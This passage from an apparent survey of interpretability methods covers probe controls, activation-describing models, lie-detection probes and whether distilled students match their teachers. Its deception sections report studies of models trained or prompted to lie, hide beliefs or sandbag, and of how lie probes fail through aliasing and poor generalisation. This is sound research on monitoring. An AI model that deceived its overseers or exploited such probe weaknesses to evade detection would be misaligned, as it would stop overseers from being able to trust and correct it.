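| Parts of speech | 94.0 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
| Type of named entity | 88.4 | 35.9 | 15.9 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 84.1 | 53.1 | 33.4 |

An untrained network scrambles its input but still gives different words different activations, which is enough for the probe to learn some of the task. For parts of speech, the 46-point gap in accuracy between the trained and untrained networks is due to GPT-2's training. However, training also raised accuracy on the random tags by 24 points, so some of the gap may arise because training makes it easier for the probe to look up each word's tag, and not from any representation of grammar. A careful study needs both the untrained network, to measure the effect of training, and the random tags, to measure how much the probe can learn by lookup.

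### Counting the bits

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed another approach based on *description length* in 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as a shift from asking whether one can extract a property to asking how easily one can do so. In one version, a sender must transmit all the labels to a colleague who already has the activations. The sender trains a probe on a small first batch, uses its predictions to encode the next batch, then adds that batch to the training set and repeats. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so good predictions make the message short.

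Coin-flip labels take at least one bit each to encode on average, however well the probe fits the earlier batches. If each word has a fixed random tag, the tag takes many bits to encode the first time the word appears and very few afterwards. With 45 equally likely tags, a new word's tag takes about 5.5 bits, so the tags for 10,000 distinct words take about 55,000 bits. With a probe that can pick up a general signal for "noun", a new word's tag takes far fewer bits because the probe can predict it.

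A probe is therefore penalised in proportion to how much it has to memorise, and nobody needs to pick a size limit in advance. This is consistent with Hewitt and Liang's finding that cutting the training set to a tenth or a hundredth made their part-of-speech probes more selective. The message length still depends on the type of probe and the order of the batches, so it is meaningful only for comparing layers or models probed in the same way.

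### Controls for position in a chain of thought

A probe can also look up labels using features other than the word. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed the activations that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B produce while writing out their reasoning. They copied the activations at each step into a second run of the same question, in which the model had to answer immediately. If the second run gave the right answer, they labelled the step "recovering". They then used a linear probe to predict this label from the activations at that step.

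They split the data by question because steps in the same chain of reasoning resemble each other, so no probe was tested on a chain it had seen in training. They also chose the strength of the penalty on large weights without using the test questions. One shortcut remained. Early steps recover the answer more often than late ones, and the same positions, such as the fifth step, recur in every chain. A probe could therefore infer a step's position and predict the success rate for that position.

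One of their controls gives every step at a given position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among steps at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but destroys any link to the particular question. They report the results as AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a positive case above a negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The averages over 25 tasks were:

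| Labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| One random label per position | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Position thus explains only a small part of the score. On questions about causal judgement, Qwen's probe found almost nothing, scoring 0.52, slightly below its control with random labels. But neither control accounts for the word being written at each step. If steps at which the model writes a digit recover the answer more often, a probe that recognizes digits would pass both controls. A control in the style of Hewitt and Liang, with one random label per word, would test for that.

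The same study gives a reason not to read an explanation off a probe's weights. Suppose one unit's activation is $s + n$, where $s$ is the property and $n$ is noise, and another unit's activation is $n$. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so the second gets a large weight even though it carries no information about the property. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared their probes' weights with the average difference between recovering and other steps. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the median similarity was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. Refitting the probes on different questions also changed the weights more than it changed the average difference.

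None of these controls shows that the model uses the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking this by removing the probe's direction from the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. In the two-unit example, removing the direction of the probe's weights leaves $s + 2n$, which is noisier but still informative. Because information can remain in this way, some methods repeat the removal with new probes.

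### Models that describe activations

Some researchers now replace the probe with a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wide mix of tasks. The tasks listed on Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* page include answering yes-or-no questions about a text and predicting the words before or after the position the activation came from.

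Such a describer is in effect a probe with billions of parameters and a great deal of stored knowledge about the world. It can answer correctly from that knowledge, or it can reconstruct the target's input from the activations and answer from that text, which researchers call *text inversion*.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared describers that receive activations with models given only the text. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a describer trained from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64%, and so did the same model given only the text. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model did better, averaging 68% against the describer's 61%. A good score on these questions therefore cannot show that the describer learned anything from the activations that it couldn't work out from the text.

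Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up countries and foods, and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies. The describer, which had not been trained on the biographies, scored zero on all six attributes. The facts might just have been hard to find in the activations, so the reverse test is stronger evidence. For that test, they trained the describer on the invented facts and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. A describer that relied only on the activations should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but even those came from a set of answers that only the describer had learned.

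Jakkli and colleagues tested whether the describer's answers changed when the text stayed the same but the information given to the model differed. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that a model had written both when solving a complete problem and when solving one with information missing. The describer had to determine whether information was missing, and in 53 of the 54 cases it gave the same answer for both versions. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from the activations, it kept answering 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. On topics that Chinese models censor, it sometimes revealed more when given no activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of the work, recommends running the describer without activations as a standard check.

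Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues reply in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that some of these failures come from how the tests were scored. Describers built on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything. When the task was to detect whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, the original describer had an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.83, so its probability of saying "yes" did contain a signal. That probability may also have shifted on the 54 phrases without changing the answer. But this reply covers only some of the evidence, since Jakkli and colleagues' test of the same behaviour already used AUC and got 0.60. Bauer and colleagues also trained describers on questions about what a model would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. Overall scores improved, but further training on narrow tasks did not make the describers better than simple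 linear probes.

There is also evidence that describers can read the model. *Activation Oracles* reports that describers recovered biographical facts and harmful tendencies that a model had acquired through fine-tuning, even though these did not appear in the input and the describers' training included no fine-tuned models. This is the right kind of test because neither the input nor the describer's own knowledge supplies the answer.

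Other describers are trained without questions. In a *natural-language autoencoder*, one model turns an activation into text and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text. A better reconstruction is supposed to mean a better description. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. For a released describer of Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, even though its overall score was 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. The 2% is a lower bound because the test misses many claims that matter, but the score reflects the gist of a text far more than its details.

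Dingeto also trained such pairs on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the two models developed a private code, false wording that the second model needed for its reconstruction. This is overfitting to the evaluator. When Dingeto replaced the second model with one trained separately, the reconstruction depended on only 8–23% of the coded details, down from 53–89%, while true claims still mattered.

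These describers can still pick up something new. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them, unchanged, to twelve copies of their target models that others had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. Some of these matches may come from the hints, since a good guesser could work out the word from the text.

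Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make text inversion the explicit goal in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. Their describer only reconstructs the input, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction, so a reader can see where a mistake came from. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this system scored 0.61 out of 1, against 0.49 for the best describer that answers questions directly. The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from adapting to that judge. The result also suggests that such benchmarks reward recovering the input, as Li and colleagues had argued, because the higher-scoring describer was built only to recover text.

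A describer's failure to mention something is not good evidence that it is absent. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that, after fine-tuning, a describer could not name a concept that a linear probe could still find in the describer's own activations, and that its wrong answers were usually confident.

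## Do probes for truthfulness and deception hold up outside their training data?

A probe for lying would be far more useful than a probe for nouns, because its scores could count as evidence of what a model believes or intends. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes two hopes for such probes. The weak hope is that a probe adds a useful signal to an audit, even if it responds to something that accompanies lying. The strong hope is that it can support a confident claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G". This requires the probe to detect the belief itself, including in lies unlike those in its training data.

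### From contrasting prompts to a threshold

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common recipe:

1. Take a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Insert it as the model's reply to the prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and again with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
2. Record the activations at one layer for every token (word or part of a word) of the reply except the last five. Leaving out the ending stops the probe from judging whether the statement is true.
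3. Fit a linear probe that predicts which prompt came first. Its weights form a direction in the space of activations.
4. Score a new reply by how far its activations lie along that direction, averaged over its tokens, and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that it flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

Researchers usually report AUROC, also called AUC. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 means every lie scores above every honest reply, and 0 means the reverse.

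In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes of this kind on strategic deception, such as concealing insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the probes' AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probes caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. With that detection rate and 1% false alarms, if one reply in 1,000 is a lie, only about 7% of flagged replies are lies.

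A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold either. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that reached an AUROC of 0.936 on one set of lies but flagged none of the 139 lies in that set at the standard threshold.

### Other kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested how well probes trained on one kind of truth in Llama-3.3-70B work on others. They used five types of true and false statements (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) and two kinds of lie. In *sycophantic* lies, the model drops its own answer to a science question after a user with an impressive biography gives a different one. In *expectation-inverted* lies, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and the researchers count a true one as the lie.

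Probes scored above 0.95 when tested on the domain they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five truth types worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth types. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on every domain as the best single-domain probe.

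Ying and colleagues could predict these results almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$) from a similarity between the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ of two probes:

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, so this formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. A probe therefore transfers to a new kind of lie if it ranks the replies much as a probe trained on that kind would. The correlation helps diagnose a failure but can't be used to predict one, because computing it requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

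### When two labels always coincide

Suppose the honest answer and some other variable take the same value in every training example. A probe that predicts one also predicts the other, and we can't tell from those examples which it has learned. This is *aliasing*, the same problem as telling $x$ from $|x|$ using only positive inputs.

Jayabahu built a game in which it is exact. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

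| Who asks | True bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Training a truth probe only on trials with allies, where the model is honest, can't separate the truth from the prescribed answer. The two are identical in every ally trial, so training a probe for one is the same calculation as training it for the other. Testing on held-out ally trials doesn't help, because the two match there as well. Control tasks with random labels don't help either, since they measure how much a probe can memorise, not which of two real signals it detects.

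In the rival rows, the columns have opposite labels, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, but the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. The truth was therefore still linearly decodable, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide it.

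The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. Another of Jayabahu's experiments shows the ambiguity more directly. Two probes on Llama-3.1-8B both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival trials.

These results don't show what the model believes. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a leftover copy of it. When the model instead had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both roles could still find it, but only at deeper layers, and no model lied reliably in that version. Adding the successful probe's direction to the Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so the model may not use that direction. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the low scores in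 other studies. The result shows only that a score below chance is not enough to conclude that a model is hiding what it knows.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on false denials, in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question. Most probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19. The researchers infer that the model represents such a denial as the inverse of an ordinary fabrication. But a probe trained on half of these denials reached about 0.95 on the other half, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to detect them. A claim about what a model hides should not rest on one layer, because scores can vary widely between layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained with one recipe scored 0.109 on false denials a quarter of the way through the network and 0.936 at the middle.

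### Aliasing in published probes

A probe trained on identical replies to honest and deceptive prompts can learn to detect the instruction rather than deception, because only the instruction differs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most probes trained on such pairs were near perfect on familiar data. On a new test that also paired identical replies with different prompts, all but one stayed above 0.95. On role-play, where the content of the reply makes it a lie, the best score was 0.706. A similar probe on a larger model had reached 0.964 on role-play, so model size may partly explain the lower score.

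von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for particular aliases. They asked models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. At first, every false reply followed a character prompt and every true reply followed the ordinary one, so a probe could do well just by recognising the prompt. They then placed both replies after the character prompt.

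A further test separated truth from compliance. The model had to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank the correct but badly formatted "(13)" as more truthful than the obedient "[11]". These are some of the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Each reply after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
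| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, about 130,000 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the answers mostly backwards. The exception scored 0.956 there but ranked answers backwards on other tests, so it was no better than the rest.

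The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. To separate truth from compliance, they included training examples that order the model to answer wrongly, so the probe's perfect score on compliance is unsurprising. The 0.976 on characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. Other aliases probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for particular aliases, but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the character prompt.

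### Better directions or better data

One remedy is to limit which directions a probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-play lies in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They split the activations into the 100 directions of greatest variance, then used labelled test examples to search for the directions that transferred best. They found sets of 8 to 15 directions on which a probe trained only on role-play nearly matched one trained on the test domain. These were not the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily.

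To choose directions without test labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model look at examples from each end of every direction and judge whether the contrast would generalize. The 19 directions it picked closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search on one insider-trading test, but only 25% on sandbagging.

A second remedy is to train probes on *persona coordinates*. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each role, found the three main directions along which the roles differ, and trained probes only on the activations' coordinates along those directions. This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets but made some probes worse on the dataset they were trained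 on.

At 70 billion parameters, the same method did worse than an ordinary probe (0.639 against 0.732 on unfamiliar datasets). Al Zami and colleagues had more success with the simple difference between the average deceptive role and the average honest one, which needs no labelled lies. With ten extra roles, including some that deny knowing things they know, this method scored 0.916. It also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma but not on Qwen.

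On false denials, though, these directions mostly tracked the wording. The direction built from the new roles alone flagged 88% of false denials and 95% of honest ones. When the lie and the honest reply were the same sentence, the direction built from the full set of roles scored 0.721, while random directions reached 0.733. Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. That direction scored 0.793 with the wording held constant.

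The third remedy is better training data. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. The gains below come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Remedy | Study | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 selected directions, insider trading | Yoo and Skapars | 0.706 | 0.881 |
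| 19 selected directions, sandbagging | Yoo and Skapars | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Difference between roles, Llama-3.3-70B | Al Zami and colleagues | 0.732 | 0.916 |
| Difference between roles, Qwen2.5-72B | Al Zami and colleagues | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Best single pair of prompts | Natarajan and colleagues | 0.689 | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each test set | Natarajan and colleagues | 0.689 | 0.797 |
| Training on the model's own labelled replies | Al Zami and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.878 |

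The 0.797 is a ceiling, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best prompts for each test set using its own labels.

Variety alone does not reliably make probes more accurate. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the full mixture was never the best training set. When Cooney and colleagues tried more varied prompts, their median accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. New examples probably help only if they separate the property being probed from another that coincides with it in the existing data. Moustafa and colleagues took all three kinds of lie from DolusChat, and the probe trained on that collection scored lowest on the compliance test. von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe only on cities, Spanish translations and chemical elements, but some of their examples separated truth from obedience.

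### One direction or many

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is too varied for one detector, and that companies should build probes for the kinds of lie that worry them most. Their evidence is suggestive, but when they generated test data for 16 types of deception, the probe designed for each type ranked among the top three for that type in only eight cases.

Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific directions coexist, and that probes trained on narrow data miss the general ones. Their probe trained on every domain is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it could be combining specific directions. Suppose lies of kind A raise only activation $a$, and lies of kind B raise only activation $b$. A probe that adds $a$ and $b$ will detect both kinds, even though they have nothing in common, but will miss a third kind that raises neither. Ying and colleagues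 suggest that their general directions may be such sums. In their experiments, steering Llama-3.1-8B along domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it.

A better test is to leave one kind of lie out of training and test the probe on it. Al Zami and colleagues did this on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on all but one dataset averaged 0.850 on the one left out, or 0.915 excluding false denials. A probe that only summed unrelated directions would not do that well on a kind of lie absent from its training data. Most of these lies therefore seem to share something that probes trained on a single dataset miss, although it could be something that accompanies lying, such as disobedience, rather than the lie itself.

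Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "lie". When the prompt asks for a falsehood and the model states a truth, Ying and colleagues label the reply a lie, while von Klinski and colleagues label it honest, so no probe can match both sets of labels, whatever the model represents.

Nearly all these lies come from models that researchers prompted to lie. The strong hope is that probes will also work on models that acquired a hidden aim in training, so Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One believes that its user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief was real, they looked for it in the model's written reasoning and in its behaviour, such as feminine word forms in French translations. The standard probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of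 its accuracy on lies and on honest replies, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely above chance.

Training a probe on labelled lies from the target model might help, but a developer who has never caught the model lying has no such examples. To produce them deliberately, the developer must know what the model believes, and Cooney and colleagues point out that finding that out is already a form of lie detection.

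## Does a distilled student work the way its teacher does?

A distilled student stands in for the whole teacher model, rather than for one property as a lie probe does, so researchers can use it to study almost any question about the teacher. The student may be small enough to analyze part by part, have public weights when the teacher's are secret, or belong to a type of model that people can interpret. Stanton and colleagues cite earlier work that distilled large networks into simpler ones to gain insight into medical diagnoses and sentiment in text. Such insight depends on how closely the student matches the teacher, which their 2021 study distinguished from the student's accuracy.

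### Training on probabilities

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities. Distillation adds an adjustable number $\tau$, called the *temperature*, to this last step. If $z_j$ is the score for answer $j$, its probability is

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

Suppose a teacher gives a photograph scores of 5 for "cat", 2 for "fox" and 0 for "bus". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 4 they are 57%, 27% and 16%, so the less likely answers count for more in training. The student's weights are adjusted to minimise

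$$\mathcal{L} = -\tau^2 \sum_j p_j^{\text{teacher}} \log p_j^{\text{student}}$$

averaged over the distillation inputs, with both sets of probabilities at the same temperature. Apart from a term that the student can't affect, this is $\tau^2$ times the KL divergence. At very high temperatures, training pushes the student to match the teacher's raw scores, with every answer counting equally. Many recipes add a second term for the true labels. Stanton and colleagues mostly left it out, because they wanted the closest possible copy.

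The smaller probabilities in a teacher's output contain information that a plain label lacks, such as that a particular cat looks more like a fox than a bus. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) tested whether that information matters by training networks on a tenth of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Networks trained on the true labels reached 35% test accuracy. Spreading a little of each label's probability evenly over the other classes barely changed that, but training on the probabilities of a teacher trained on the full set raised it to 61%.

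A language model gives probabilities for the next token at every position. In *soft* distillation, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher returns only text, the student can train on that text instead, which is called *hard* distillation.

### Students as large as their teachers

Stanton and colleagues first tested an easy case, a small network that was 84% to 86% accurate after training on 200 handwritten digits. They distilled it into a student of the same design, using the teacher's answers on 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 other images of handwritten characters. The student gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test digits. The teacher got about 15% of them wrong, so the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

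The same approach failed on CIFAR-100. Teacher and student were both ResNet-56s, image networks with 56 layers, and the researchers added up to 50,000 synthetic images to the distillation data. With little distillation data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it could not have copied the teacher exactly. Adding images made the student less accurate and made it agree with the teacher more often on test data, but agreement stayed below 80%.

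Accuracy and fidelity can improve together. Extra images slightly improved both when the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which is more accurate than a single network. But the best recipe for a five-network ensemble, which used a temperature of 4 and trained on blends of pairs of images, reached only 86% agreement. Flipping and cropping the images instead, at the same temperature, gave 84.5%, and students of an unrelated teacher often agreed nearly as much.

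Stanton and colleagues also checked whether the incomplete agreement was due to something particular to this set-up. Using deeper students raised agreement by at most 2 to 3 percentage points. Agreement stayed at or below 85% with another family of image networks, and was between 80% and 90% on a much larger image collection. On film reviews, it was 86% with a single teacher and 91% with an ensemble of five, though agreement is easier to reach there because a review could only be positive or negative.

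### Two causes of a poor copy

A distilled student can differ from its teacher partly because it overfits the distillation images. When flips and crops were the only data augmentation, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its teacher almost perfectly on those images but much less on test images. Many different students can match the teacher on the distillation images, so the images don't determine which one training will produce.

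A student matches its teacher less closely when it is distilled on the teacher's own training images. The teacher classifies nearly all of those images correctly and with high confidence, so its outputs on them carry little information about the mistakes it makes elsewhere. Stanton and colleagues trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100, then distilled students on that half, the other half, or both. Students distilled on the unused half agreed with their teachers more often on test images than those distilled on the teacher's half, though they were less accurate. Using both halves gave the highest agreement, but it was still only about 85%.

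The other cause is that training fails to make the student match the teacher even on the distillation data. With 50,000 synthetic images added, agreement on those data was 95%. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, it was only 60%. The student doesn't fit its own examples, so this is not overfitting. It also differs from the straight line fitted to $x \sin x$, which had too little capacity, because a student with the teacher's design has enough.

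The two causes trade off against each other. More varied inputs leave the student less room to differ from the teacher on new ones, but they make the distillation data harder to match. The recipe with only 60% agreement on its own training images did better on test images than some recipes that had fitted theirs more closely. A small gap between agreement on training data and on held-out data is therefore not enough to show that the student matches its teacher, because both figures may be low.

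To find out whether a perfect copy was within reach, Stanton and colleagues used a smaller network, ResNet-20, and altered it so that identical weights would guarantee identical answers. After 300 passes through the data, student and teacher agreed on 79% of the training images. After 5,000 passes they agreed on 83%. The researchers then started the student partway to the teacher's final weights:

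$$\theta_{\text{student}} = \lambda\, \theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \theta_{\text{random}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training still ended in a poor match. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. One can picture the loss as a landscape of valleys, with the teacher's weights at the bottom of one. Training moves downhill, so a student that starts too far away settles in a different valley. An exact copy exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it without a head start that requires the teacher's weights, which someone studying a closed model doesn't have.

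Starting the student from the teacher's *initial* weights, those it had before training, did not improve test agreement, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start. The two networks' internal activations did become slightly more alike on a measure called CKA, which compares which inputs each network represents as similar and equals 1 for a perfect match. In the last of three stages, CKA rose from 0.885 to 0.890. So two networks can have similar activations and still give different answers on almost a quarter of inputs.

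### What the student gets from this particular teacher

Some of the agreement comes from the teacher. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies networks that sort jets, the sprays of particles produced in colliders. In all 30 teacher–student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about whether to accept a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. If students matched their teachers only because both had learned the task well, the choice of teacher would not have this effect.

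Mason-Williams and colleagues found almost no effect of this kind on TinyImageNet, but they found a clearer one in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. On their distance measure, a network trained without the teacher's answers was 0.195 from the teacher, and one trained mostly on those answers was 0.141 away, so distillation reduced the distance by just over a quarter.

The amount of data may explain part of the difference between such results. Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the student's share of the teacher's training data and found that the students that gained most from distillation also had the largest increases in agreement with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%. They propose revising Stanton and colleagues' conclusion, because matching the teacher does seem to account for much of the benefit when data are scarce.

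They also compared the networks' internal activations. On photographs, distilled students had activations much more like the teacher's than students trained on labels did, although they had seen only the teacher's outputs. Distilled students with different random initial weights resembled one another more than any other pairs did. But small language models distilled on books often had activations less like their teacher's than models trained without the teacher did. This gives little support for inferring how a language model works from its student, although the experiment used small models and a single measure of similarity.

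### Final answers, written reasoning and circuits

A student language model can have a high agreement score and still differ greatly from its teacher. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) reports that a student fine-tuned in the ordinary way agreed with the teacher's most likely next token 94.25% of the time, yet its full set of probabilities was slightly further from the teacher's than before training. A second student was trained by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities supply the training signal at each token. It agreed slightly less often, 93.82% of the time, but its probabilities were closer to the teacher's than the first student's were.

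Small disagreements also add up over a long reply, so two models that agree on most tokens can still give different replies. If they agree on 94% of tokens and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all of the first 100 tokens only 0.2% of the time. This calculation doesn't predict how often replies will differ in substance, because real disagreements cluster and different words can mean the same thing.

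The agreement score can even rise because the student has degenerated into repetition. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) warns that repetitive text is easy for both models to predict, so a student that repeats itself can score well on its own output. In two of the three teacher–student pairs tested, the most degenerate students had the highest agreement scores. Testing how well the student predicts text written by the teacher avoids this problem.

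In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared final answers and written reasoning. They distilled Qwen-2.5 and LLaMA-3 models into students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested the students on 19 tasks. Distillation improved average scores by up to 10% for the smaller students, but by only about 1.3% for the 7-billion-parameter students. On two sets of simple arithmetic problems, small students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher 89.1% and 94.5% of the time.

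The similarity between each student's reasoning and its teacher's was measured with BLEU, which counts the runs of words that two texts share. On six sets of mathematics problems, the correlation between a student's performance and its BLEU score ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none was statistically significant. Correlations between performance and agreement on the final answer were also mostly weak, though on one set it was −0.63. A second measure, which compared meaning instead of wording, ranked the students almost identically to BLEU, so the choice of measure does not explain the weak correlations with reasoning similarity.

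Ramesh and colleagues' correlations show that a student's resemblance to its teacher did not predict how well it performed, so a good test score is poor evidence that a student reasons like its teacher. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that distillation may fail to preserve the teacher's "structured decision-making", because the correlations don't show how closely any student resembled the teacher. Distillation brought the students' written reasoning closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did. But written steps are also outputs, and two models can write the same steps after different internal computations.

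Comparing circuits is a more direct way to check whether two models work alike than comparing outputs. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares the 12-layer GPT-2 with its 6-layer student, DistilGPT-2. It examines two well-studied circuits in the teacher and notes that some of the teacher's components have no direct structural counterpart in the shallower student. A diagram of the student's circuit would have to omit or merge those components, no matter how closely the two models' outputs matched.

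Researchers can train a student directly to have internal workings similar to its teacher's. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a second objective that trains chosen attention heads in a 1-billion-parameter Llama student to resemble particular heads in its 8-billion-parameter teacher. But this transfers a mechanism that researchers have already found in the teacher, so they can't use it to find mechanisms they don't yet know about, which is what they would want a student for.

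### What students don't inherit

A student may not have memorised everything its teacher has. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web passages, then distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages. As a control, they fine-tuned another 1.4-billion-parameter model on the passages without a teacher. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 exactly.

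| Model family | Teacher | Distilled student | Same-size model without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.33% | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| OLMo-2 | 8.90% | 0.09% | 0.40% |
| Qwen-3 | 3.45% | 0.26% | 0.86% |

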